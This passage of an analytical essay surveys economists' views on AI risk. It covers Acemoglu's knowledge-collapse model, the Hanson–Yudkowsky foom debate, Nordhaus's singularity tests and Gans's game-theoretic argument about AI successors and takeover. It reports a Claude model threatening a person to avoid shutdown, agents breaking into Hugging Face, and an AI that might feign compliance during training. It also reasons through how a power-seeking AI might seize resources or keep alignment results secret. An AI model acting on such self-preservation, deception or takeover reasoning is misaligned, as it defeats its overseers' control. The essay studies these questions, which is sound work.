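The collapse happens only if the AI is accurate enough and people respond by sharply cutting their own learning. In occupations with compulsory training, knowledge shrinks but does not vanish. AI therefore has a best level of accuracy, above which further improvement makes people worse off in the long run. The MIT Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes the policy this implies. Governments would first impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents until the stock of knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap their accuracy.

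Acemoglu's case for pausing AI does not depend on people losing control of it. The policy is uncomfortable because a government would have to tell patients that their diagnoses will be worse than they could be, so that doctors keep learning. Patients who could afford to travel would go to countries without a cap. The Stone Center also mentions a gentler remedy, making it easier for people to pool what they know in public forums and open archives. In the model, this makes people better off at every level of AI accuracy, and it seems the better place to start.

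The evidence is still thin. The summary cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, but a programmer who no longer posts a question may have found the answer faster. Much also depends on whether AI itself adds to the common stock of knowledge. According to the summary, this would make a collapse less likely, but the effect would have to be very strong to prevent erosion altogether. AI is now adding a good deal to knowledge in mathematics. The model is more convincing in fields where knowledge comes from dealing with patients or old machinery, because AI has less to contribute there.

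A collapse of this kind might count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, as a permanent tyranny would, even though it would not kill anyone directly. Acemoglu doesn't use that term for it, but like the people he once told to stop worrying, he is concerned about changes that society can't reverse.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu proposes to improve the labor market by changing what companies build. In February 2026 he, Autor and Johnson defined pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They gave three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics as examples. The first gives untrained people instructions for doing the work, so airlines stop paying for mechanics' training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, though it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, and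 because hardly anyone does that job yet, no one is worse off. They consider only tools that create new tasks, like the third, to be clearly pro-worker.

They found some promising tools already in use. Schneider Electric, a French company, has an assistant that suggests repairs to electricians and engineers and has reportedly halved the time they spend on maintenance reports. A Chinese delivery platform built a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers who can't hear. These couriers had worse customer ratings than the others, but the chatbot closed that gap, and they began to outperform the other couriers.

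Acemoglu and colleagues think such tools are too rare because of distorted incentives. A manager may prefer a machine that weakens workers' bargaining position, even if it produces less. The biggest AI companies already know how to sell automation. Acemoglu and colleagues also think AI researchers are in the grip of an ideology that treats AGI as the highest goal. MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers* quotes Acemoglu as calling the marketing of agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition."

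The nine policies they propose include public investment in AI for schools and hospitals, more competition among AI companies, a greater say for workers and legal protection for workers' expertise. They would also loosen licensing rules so that nurses, for example, could do work now reserved for doctors. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) notes that the American corporate tax code favors spending on machines over spending on training. In his July essay, Acemoglu also proposed a tax on digital advertising and a market in which experts could sell the data that AI learns from.

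The proposals drew criticism from several commentators. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, complained that after reading the paper he still didn't know what the term meant. The socialist magazine Jacobin defended Acemoglu against an attack in The Economist in *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), but also found his proposals too vague. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argued that millions of separate business decisions determine how a technology affects jobs, and that no plan from Washington can steer them.

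Gans has a point, and the best evidence for it is in the paper. The custodians' assistant is meant to give workers more independence, while the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its delivery drivers takes independence away. According to the paper, the two differ in intention but probably not much in technology. An official handing out subsidies can't inspect intentions, and an employer could turn the first tool into the second after collecting the money. The tax proposal avoids this problem because treating a dollar spent on training like a dollar spent on machinery requires no judgment about which tools are good for workers. It would also discourage kiosks that are profitable only because of a tax break.

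All of these policies depend on people still being able to do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. New tasks restored the demand for labor in the past because machines couldn't do them. An AGI that could do nearly all intellectual work could also learn most new intellectual tasks as soon as they appeared, perhaps faster than a person could retrain. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they ask why anyone who expects AGI within a few years would invest in pro-worker tools. They reply that they doubt AGI is "anywhere close to imminent." If they are wrong, workers will need a source of income other than wages, which none of the nine policies provides.

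## Robin Hanson and William Nordhaus on sudden takeoff

Unlike Acemoglu's case, Robin Hanson's main argument doesn't weaken if AGI is near, because it concerns what happens once powerful AI exists. Many people who fear extinction picture one AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it, a scenario both sides call "foom." Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single system is likely to get that far ahead of everyone else. William Nordhaus used American economic statistics to examine the broader question of whether computers would soon make the whole economy grow explosively.

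### The debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about how suddenly AI would take off. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that set off the intelligence explosion I. J. Good had described, and that the AI could go from harmless to unstoppable within weeks or even hours.

Hanson answered that innovation comes in many small pieces spread across many firms. An airliner gets better because hundreds of suppliers make slightly better engines, alloys and software, and most of them also sell to rival aircraft makers. A company with one good idea still needs other companies' ideas, and competitors soon copy the one it has.

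Yudkowsky replied that economic history is a poor guide because people have invented better tools during it, but their brains have barely changed. An AI that redesigned itself, he argued, would become better at inventing. He compared this self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Adding layers of uranium and graphite did nothing dramatic until each neutron led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron. After that the reaction doubled every two minutes.

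The same arithmetic applies to ideas. If each improvement makes k further improvements possible, and k is less than 1, the first one eventually leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

When k is 0.5 the total is 2, and when k is 0.9 it is 10. Once k reaches 1 the total has no limit. Hanson can accept the algebra and still argue that k should be much lower for a laboratory working in secret than for the world economy. In the world economy one firm's idea helps thousands of others, while the laboratory gets only the follow-up ideas it finds itself. This is a good argument about a laboratory with a few hundred researchers, but a weaker one if the laboratory can run a million copies of a capable AI researcher.

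Later events partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and within three days it was beating the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as a sign that a simple design could overtake a large body of accumulated knowledge. Hanson thought one game was weak evidence about a system that would have to be good at everything. Language models then proved good at many things with a fairly simple design, which favors Yudkowsky. But several rival companies built them, each new model was moderately better than the last, and competitors quickly copied the advances, as Hanson would have expected.

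### The assumptions behind foom

Hanson (2023), in *AI Risk, Again*, restated his position three months after ChatGPT came out. He called foom logically possible but was disappointed that so many people thought it likely. He made the same case in April in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Quillette. In its final part, which Panickssery (2023) quotes in a forum post about the essay, he puts the chance at "much less than one percent" because the story needs too many unusual things to happen together:

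- A single advance produces a very large gain.
- The advance improves abilities of nearly every kind.
- One project keeps it secret long enough to use it.
- The system becomes an agent with its own plans, when it could have remained a tool.
- Its aims change radically as it grows.
- Its owners, who test and monitor it heavily, fail to notice.

If the six assumptions were independent and each had a 40 percent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be 0.4⁶, or 0.4 percent. But they aren't independent. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the forum post, pointed out that an AI able to improve itself would tend to produce both the large gain and the broad one. If the six assumptions amount to three separate ones, the chance rises to 0.4³, or 6.4 percent.

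Some of the assumptions also look less unusual than they did in 2023. In a 2022 post, Hanson reassured readers that the latest systems did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement." Since then, AI systems have begun to help build their successors. He called chatbots especially unlike the systems people feared, but the companies that make chatbots now sell agents too. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its agents' misbehavior, so owners can miss such problems even when they have good reason to look. Hanson's doubt about the secrecy assumption has held up better, since no company has kept a decisive advance to itself for long.

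### Many AI systems under ordinary law

Most of the Quillette essay concerns a world without foom. Hanson expects something like "lawful capitalism," in which many organizations supply many AI systems and customers drop the ones that misbehave. He notes that people already live among superintelligences of a kind, because a large company can do far more thinking than any person. Companies cheat their owners and customers to some extent, and economists call what managers skim off agency rents. Hanson thinks people could tolerate AI systems that skimmed off two or four times as much, since everyone would be getting richer. In his scenario, an AI would occasionally take over the firm that ran it, as generals sometimes take over a country, and the rest of the world would carry on.

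Hanson also considers a revolt in which a coalition of AI systems seizes everyone's property. He points out that working adults could already kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mostly because they fear punishment and because one seizure would set a precedent for another with different victims, and less out of altruism. AI systems, he argues, would have the same reasons to respect property.

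The argument about precedent is strongest when nobody can tell where the seizures would stop. A coalition that took everything from humans and nothing from other AI systems would have an obvious stopping point. Hanson's own account of history also includes groups that fell behind and lost nearly everything. He correctly stresses that no single farming village conquered the world and that large regions grew together, but the farmers still took most of the foragers' land.

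Yudkowsky's side rejects an earlier step in the argument, Hanson's claim that an AI's values are "roughly chosen" by the organizations that make it and the customers who use it. A reader in LessWrong's discussion of *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* agreed with Hanson, citing reports that GPT-4 behaved far worse before its makers trained it to be helpful. Yudkowsky thinks developers choose only which behavior to reward, and that many different aims could produce the same good behavior in tests. Competition doesn't solve this problem, because customers can judge only the behavior they see.

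### Fear of descendants

Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is really about how AI systems differ from us. He calls them our "mind children" and accuses those who want to keep them under permanent control of "othering" them, treating them as a hostile group because they are different. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* excerpts an earlier post in which he compared worries about AI with worries about letting in too many immigrants or giving the next generation too much freedom to question tradition. If people from the year 1500 could see us, many would be appalled by our values, and few of us think they should have had the power to prevent us.

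This is a fair challenge to anyone whose only complaint is that the far future will be strange. But parents who accept that their children will disagree with them don't usually accept that their children will kill them. Hanson knows the difference, and he expects humans to live comfortably on their investments while AI runs most of civilization. That expectation depends on his claims about law and property, which the comparison with children can't support. If human values drift as far as he says, some people will conclude that we need more control over the future.

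### The jump that Hanson expects

Hanson doubts a local takeover much more than he doubts rapid change. He divides economic history into eras of steady growth. He estimates that world output doubled about every 250,000 years in the foraging era, about every 1,000 years in the farming era, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. The first transition made growth about 250 times faster, and the second about 67 times. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

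In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson expects the next transition within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, and thinks it would take about a decade. That counts as a gradual takeoff, and he considers ten years plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal a problem. But an economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteen-fold in a year, growth that takes sixty years at today's pace. Courts and legislatures would have to adapt sixty times as fast or hand the work to machines. Hanson has conceded that people who don't speed up with the world face greater danger unless they have allies who do.

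Hanson still thinks this is far off. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he treats AI as a general-purpose technology (the title's "GPT") like steam or electricity, and predicts that it will take decades to have a large effect on the economy. He left graduate school in 1984 to join an earlier AI boom and says he gullibly believed its hype. He now believes he can understand the big picture without following the technical details closely. That may be safe for predicting how fast hospitals and insurers change, but it's a risky way to judge what a laboratory's newest system can do.

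### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as the point when economic growth exceeds 20 percent a year. He noted that the cost of computing had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year since 1940, but that this did not necessarily affect the whole economy, since information cannot replace food. The effect depends on how easily information can replace other things, such as labor, energy and materials.

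Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If firms use 2 percent more information relative to other inputs when its relative price falls by 1 percent, the elasticity is 2. Suppose the relative price falls by half. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much information relative to other inputs, so their relative spending on it rises by 19 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and their relative spending falls by 29 percent. As the price keeps falling, information comes to dominate the economy if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, information shrinks to a trivial expense and further progress in computing hardly matters.

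In Nordhaus's model, output grows at the rate

α × (growth in the quality of capital + growth in its quantity) + (1 − α) × growth in labor,

where α is roughly capital's share of income. If quality improves by 10 percent a year, quantity grows by 3 percent and labor stays the same, output grows by 5.2 percent when α is 0.4 and by 10.4 percent when α is 0.8. The extra output then pays for more capital, which raises growth again. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, and growth went off the charts after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell toward zero, yet by year 80 their wages were growing by 200 percent a year, because even a crumb of such an economy was huge.

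Nordhaus then listed the signs that should appear in the statistics if a singularity were approaching, and checked for them in American data that mostly ended in 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
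| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, about a century away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Growing slowly | Positive, more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computing show up in other industries | No broad sign | Negative |

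To estimate when a singularity might occur, Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive results to 80 percent, the level at which growth took off in his simulation. He concluded that the singularity was not near. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson praised a 2015 draft of the paper as a good standard for later work and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

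Nordhaus's dates are the least reliable part of his paper. A straight-line projection tends to put the date too late when growth is accelerating, as it does in his own model. His data also come from a time when AI could not write a usable page of text. In the introduction to the final version, Nordhaus (2021), reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls the conclusion "tentative" and says the tests can give early warning. Rerunning them today would still give a negative result on productivity, which grew at about its postwar average in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centers has probably strengthened the result on information capital.

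### How one slow task holds back the rest

Economists who expect modest growth usually argue from bottlenecks. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces only houses. Each house takes one worker a year to design and another a year to build, so the economy completes 50 houses a year. AI then cuts the work of designing a house to a thousandth of what it was. A house now takes 1.001 years of work, so the economy completes 99.9 houses a year, only about twice as many as before. If AI later cuts design work to a millionth of the original amount, output rises by only about a tenth of a house a year.

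Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang give a similar example of an economy that produces think pieces and buildings. If writing becomes a hundred times faster, the economy may only double. This result depends on people needing both products. If they would accept more think pieces in place of new buildings, the economy could grow much more.

The limit disappears as AI takes over the remaining work. If s is the share of all work that becomes a thousand times cheaper, output grows by a factor of 1/(s/1000 + 1 − s).

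| Share of work that becomes a thousand times cheaper | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Most of the gain from automation comes from the last few percent of tasks, so bottlenecks can keep growth modest for a long time and then stop mattering fairly suddenly. Charles Jones, who modeled the trade-off between growth and extinction, based an article on this idea in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. In the Chinese translation published by Huxiu, he calls the unautomated tasks "weak links." He expects them to slow AI's effect, but thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the journal's managing editor emphasizes the period of modest growth. Jones also writes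 that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously. After he finished the article, Anthropic approached him about a job, and he went on leave from Stanford to work there.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen's growth forecast applies the bottleneck argument to institutions. In August 2023 he guessed that advanced AI would raise American growth by a quarter to half a percentage point a year. According to Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he reasoned that the world had gained vast numbers of educated people without any visible increase in American growth, which was faster in the 1960s. Raising annual growth from 2 to 2.5 percent would turn an income of $80,000 into about $275,000 after fifty years, instead of about $215,000.

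In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, about seven times Acemoglu's yearly estimate, and called this "very much a guess." He expects a slow take-off partly because slow-moving sectors such as government and education take up a growing share of the economy. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve them. He also cites the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the worst performer in some kinds of work determines the quality of the whole, and Cowen expects that humans will soon be the worst performers. He adds that electricity may have taken forty years to spread and that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 percent.

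These are good reasons to expect delay where people and AI work together, but they don't apply to work that AI does alone. AI research is becoming that kind of work, and it doesn't need a drug regulator's approval. Growth near 2 percent a year is also recent. The farming economy Hanson describes grew by about 0.07 percent a year, so 2 percent would have seemed explosive to farmers then. Cowen says his forecast doesn't rest on pessimism about the technology itself, so it isn't evidence that AI will stay weak.

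### The case for explosive growth

Other economists and forecasters think AI could restart an old feedback loop. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people, so growth kept speeding up. The loop broke when richer parents began having fewer children. If machines can do the work of researchers, an economy can again turn extra output into more researchers by building more machines. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. His median projection had output becoming infinite in 2047. Since output can't be infinite, the model must fail before then, but it suggests that growth need not be steady.

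Nordhaus knew of models like these and gave two reasons why growth economists hadn't taken them seriously. Productivity growth had not been speeding up, and the models assumed that ideas never become harder to find. The first reason reflects a world in which only people did research. The second is more serious, because if each new discovery takes twice as much effort as the last, a laboratory that doubles its AI workforce every year makes discoveries only at a steady pace.

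In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, Clancy calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress, roughly the time it took to get from covered wagons to rockets. He doubts that economists' models can be trusted so far outside experience. That doubt applies equally to models that predict steady growth after machines can do everything people do.

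### Forecasts against the record

Forecasts of AI's abilities have fared very differently from forecasts of its economic effects. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, though their six-month predictions would have done well if stretched to between six and eighteen months.

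Benjamin Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September. He had also given AI a 7 percent chance of solving an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected this around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow.

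But Todd and most other forecasters had also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI was helping with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, a little more than the 4 percent most people had predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, sooner than the superforecasters had predicted, but that is less than a thousandth of world output. Cowen's and Hanson's expectations about the economy have held up so far, but anyone who inferred from slow growth that AI was progressing slowly has been badly wrong.

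People can quickly become less sure that a bottleneck will slow AI progress. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lengthened his AI timelines after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off* (2025), he explains that the models don't get better with practice as a human assistant would. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

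The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the singularity has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed." Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him as saying that he still unloads the dishwasher but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. By Nordhaus's definition, the singularity hasn't begun, because the economy isn't growing anywhere near 20 percent a year, but both men's descriptions could be accurate for the same year.

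### Danger before growth

Slow growth doesn't show that AI is safe, because a system can be dangerous before many people use it. The atomic bomb cost less than 1 percent of American output during the years it took to develop. An economist who studied the national accounts in July 1945 would have found no sign that one aircraft could soon destroy a city. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training, so they had contributed nothing to economic output. Faculty senates and drug regulators slow useful applications of AI, but a system can attack a power grid without their approval.

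Weak links that hold back a builder make an attacker's job easier, because breaking one link is enough to break the chain. Geoffrey Miller, replying to Hanson's essay on the forum, imagined a government in a crisis that orders an AI agent to cripple an enemy's ability to fight. The agent follows the order literally, shutting down dams, airports and power plants and killing millions of people, and the enemy then releases its own agent. This scenario involves neither foom nor superintelligence, and GDP hardly changes until the disaster.

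On extinction in particular, Hanson's side can argue that an AI system that killed everyone while it still depended on people to repair its power plants would soon stop running. A system that cared about its own survival would wait until machines could do nearly every job, and by then the economy would be growing fast enough for Nordhaus's tests to detect. This is a real reason to expect some warning, but it assumes a patient and well-informed system, and the agents of 2026 were reckless. It also doesn't cover a system that gained control early and kept people working until it no longer needed them.

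Nordhaus expected warning signals of the day when workers lose their place in the economy, but he was much more worried about the machines themselves. In the same paper he called it "super-naïve" to trust rules that forbid robots to harm people, because a single unethical designer could leave them out. He expected rival powers to race toward superintelligence and counted the machines among the possible adversaries. He noted that the United States already spent about 5 percent of its output on defense and might have to spend far more.

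## Joshua Gans's argument that a superintelligence would restrain itself

Joshua Gans accepts more of the extinction argument than Hanson does. He grants that one AI might become strong enough to take everything from everyone, and that its makers might be unable to stop it. But he thinks the AI would have a reason not to become that strong, because it would first have to build a more powerful system, and it would have no better way of controlling that system than people have of controlling the AI.

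Gans (2017) modeled this argument formally in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, more than five years before Cowen complained that nobody had such a model. His model comes closer to what Cowen wanted than Jones's models do, because it derives a takeover from the AI's choices instead of starting from a guessed probability. Gans released the paper again through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in 2018, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2026.

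### An economy in which the strong take everything

Gans started from the "jungle" economy of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In most economic models, people own things and trade them, but in this one anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Using power takes no resources, and the weak can't band together. If an AI is stronger than the strongest person and always has a use for more resources, then in the only equilibrium it owns everything.

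But a new AI has no power and has to acquire it. Suppose everyone holds 10 units of resources, and the AI uses 6 units to become strong enough to overpower the next person. It gains 4 units each time and continues until it has everything. If overpowering each of the strongest people would take 15 units, it leaves them alone. It also has to get its first resources without using any, perhaps by persuading people. So far, Gans has only restated the paper-clip story and made its conditions explicit.

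He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, because specialists learn faster than generalists. The paper-clip AI might switch on a research AI that works out how to use wood as a raw material. To take resources from people, it would need an AI whose goal is power. In a 2017 post on his blog, Digitopoly, titled *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans imagines this AI as a Terminator whose off-switch the paper-clip AI holds. The Terminator would see the switch as a threat and try to remove it, which is what people fear the paper-clip AI would do to them.

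### Solving the game backward

The argument can be described as a game with two moves, using illustrative numbers. The original AI moves first. It can hold back and buy metal like any other business, which gives it 10 paper clips, or it can build a stronger successor to seize resources. If it builds the successor, the successor then either hands most of what it seizes to the original AI or keeps everything.

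| Original AI | Successor | Paper clips for the original AI | Resources for the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | – | 10 | – |
| Builds | Hands over | 100 | 20 |
| Builds | Keeps everything | 0 | 100 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last move. The successor gets 100 by keeping everything and 20 by handing it over. Nobody is strong enough to force the handover, so the successor keeps everything. The original AI foresees that building a successor would leave it with nothing, so it holds back and makes 10 paper clips instead.

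The paper-clip AI can still switch on research AIs, because they have no power and it can cut off their resources. A research AI wouldn't build a power-seeking AI, for the same reason the paper-clip AI wouldn't. Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, so the existence of a paper-clip AI couldn't make people worse off.

People are in the same position as the original AI, yet they are building successors anyway. Gans takes this for granted, writing in the blog post that everyone agrees some human will switch on a superintelligence regardless. His later paper in *Management Science*, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, assumes that the risks are real, that safe AGI is possible and that some funders will give up profit to build it. In the model, those funders still can't prevent the harm from unrestricted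 products that other firms sell. Gans therefore needs to explain why machines would be more cautious than people.

### Four assumptions

The argument works if the AI looks ahead, can't align its successor, has no safer route to power and faces no rival that might move first. The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, the AI has a 5 percent chance of aligning its successor, which wouldn't be enough to make it build one if it had no rival.

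| What changes | Holding back gives | The alternative gives | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | Hold back |
| It doesn't foresee the successor's move | 10 | 100 expected, 0 in fact | Build |
| It has a 20% chance of aligning the successor | 10 | 20 on average | Build |
| It can gain power without a successor | 10 | 60, for example | Take power itself |
| If it waits, a rival takes over 90% of the time | 1 on average | 5 on average | Build |

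Gans assumes that a superintelligent AI understands everything that follows from improving itself. But the first AI able to build a stronger successor may be no wiser than the people who built it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk from misaligned AI, and align an improved AI. He thinks the safer orders are much more likely. That seems plausible, since most people can understand why a stronger machine might turn on its maker, and very few can build a better AI model. But many of the people who can build one understand the danger and still do so.

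### A gamble on an aligned successor

The assumption about alignment has to be stronger than it looks. In the blog post, Gans says the AI must be 100 percent certain that it can keep control. The payoffs don't support that. Let q be the chance that the successor shares the original AI's aims, W the number of paper clips if it does, and H the number from holding back. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, it should build whenever

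q × W > H, or q > H/W.

In the example, that means any chance above 10 percent. If success would bring a billion paper clips, a chance of one in a hundred million is enough.

This is the best point in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a reply to Gans on LessWrong. The reply adds that a cautious human can wait for somebody else to solve alignment, because other humans have roughly similar values, but the paper-clip AI can't, because nobody else will ever fill the universe with paper clips.

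The calculation assumes that the AI values its billionth paper clip as much as its first. An AI that had no use for more than 20 would need a chance above 50 percent. Nobody knows whether a trained system would have either kind of preference. Gans doubts that a modest goal would restrain an AI. He repeats Bostrom's example of an AI told to make exactly a million paper clips, which might use up the world's resources checking that it had counted correctly.

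The LessWrong reply also suggests that an AI could copy the code that describes its goal, whereas people can't write their values down. One reader objected that an AI might have such code without having it in a separate part that can be reused. Today's language models fit the objection better than the reply, because training shapes their aims along with everything else, across billions of numbers, and leaves no line of code to copy.

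Gans considered a related solution, in which the successor collects resources, hands them over and then shuts down. He thinks the successor wouldn't shut down if it saw even a small chance that its maker would need it again, because it couldn't undo the decision. It would keep accumulating power instead. That is a reason to think the original AI would find alignment difficult, but not that it would find it impossible.

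*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum post that reaches nearly the same conclusion as Gans, makes an exception for a misaligned AI that can solve alignment. The exception matters because people hope that AI will do much of the research on alignment. If a misaligned AI became good at this research and kept the results to itself, it could build a successor that served its own aims, which would remove the restraint Gans relies on.

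### Power without a successor

Gans says the fundamental assumption of his argument is that an AI becomes a different entity when it improves itself. If an AI could change and still bind itself to its original goals, his earlier result, in which it takes everything, would hold again. He writes that his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and that he isn't calling for complacency.

Many people who work on AI risk think it is possible. A commenter on another forum post, *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, guesses that an AI as good at research as a top human would find fairly easy ways to improve while keeping its character. For example, it could choose better lessons for itself, as people do when they educate themselves. The methods that produced it would also be the best available and already known to work on an AI like it.

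An AI might also be dangerous enough without improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AIs to improve themselves if they can. On the book's companion site, in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they argue that being smarter makes nearly any goal easier to reach. Gans disputes this step, and the page does not discuss whether an AI would trust the improved version. But the book's story of an AI takeover does include an AI with this worry, as a commenter on the forum post points out. An AI that didn't dare to build a successor would have an extra reason to stop people from building one, and might take control of people to do so.

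### Rivals and developers

Suppose the original AI loses everything if another AI takes over first, which happens with probability r if it waits. Holding back is then worth only (1 − r) × H, so the AI should build if its chance of success, q, is greater than (1 − r) × H/W. As r approaches 1, almost any chance of success is worth taking. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an AI Futures Project scenario from early 2026, has two companies only a month behind the leader. If the leading company's AI paused for two months to think about alignment, it would no longer be ahead.

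Gans's argument conflicts with Hanson's because the competition that reassures Hanson would also push Gans's AI to take the gamble, so the two arguments can't simply be added together as reasons to feel safe.

The AIs might agree among themselves to hold back, as *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges them to do. One commenter reports that this happened in a tabletop exercise. All the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to set off an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the result. The exercise illustrates Gans's equilibrium well, but such games show how their human players reason about AI, not what a trained system would do.

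Developers are a bigger problem for Gans's model, in which people do nothing after they switch the AI on. A real company whose AI refused to work on a successor could retrain it or use a different one. The post concedes this, though a commenter thinks an AI might learn to comply only in situations it recognizes as training. If ninety-nine systems refuse and one agrees, the company will give the work to that one. Companies may also train AIs to care about progress for its own sake. A commenter on *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* calls that a very natural goal for AI systems, and an AI with that goal would have little reason to fear a more capable successor.

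### Evidence from recent models

The behavior of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 bears on some of these assumptions. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted so recklessly that they seem unlikely to do the careful backward reasoning the argument assumes.

The same incident counts against two other parts of the model. The agents already had the skills to break in, so they did not need a stronger successor. They also cooperated, which the jungle economy rules out. But they were roughly equal in strength, so their cooperation doesn't show that an AI would trust a successor much stronger than itself.

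Anthropic's 2025 tests give Gans some support. A Claude model that threatens a person to avoid being shut down is acting as if it had something to lose, and such a system might well treat a stronger successor as a danger. In the tests, however, it acted against a human rather than a successor. AI systems also help build their successors when developers ask, but this is only weak evidence against Gans, since a system without long-term aims of its own loses nothing by helping.

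### "I think we will be OK"

Gans gave a simpler argument in a newsletter post, *I think we will be OK*, after the NBER's conference on transformative AI, held at Stanford in September 2025. The conference volume's *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes the shift to abundant machine intelligence as perhaps the most significant economic change in human history. Gans reports that quite a few participants, mostly from Silicon Valley, saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They feared that it would get rid of people to avoid being switched off.

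The discussion centered on Jones's argument that people should be willing to pay $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of American output, to reduce the risk significantly. Gans also mentions a figure of 5 percent of output, based on the usual value of $10 million per life. The economist Judy Chevalier objected that society's spending on protection from asteroids implies a value closer to $750,000.

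Gans passes over this disagreement quickly, but it changes the result. With Chevalier's value, the product in Jones's rule of thumb falls from 3 to about 0.2, and a 1 percent risk of extinction no longer justifies any spending; the risk would have to be above 4 percent. Asteroid budgets are a doubtful guide, though, because astronomers have already found most of the largest nearby asteroids, so further spending buys less safety than it once did.

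Gans was unpersuaded for a different reason. He wrote that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Jones's spending paper doesn't require a slowdown. But Gans also argued that if people find AI too valuable even to slow down, they have no reason to threaten a superintelligence, so it has no reason to kill them in self-defense. In his view, it would become dangerous only if it stopped being economically valuable to people.

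This is another equilibrium argument, in which neither side gains by attacking. It confuses the value of AI in general with the value of a particular system. Companies value AI enormously but still retire each model when they have a better one, so their demand for AI would give a superintelligence that cared about its own survival no reason to feel safe.

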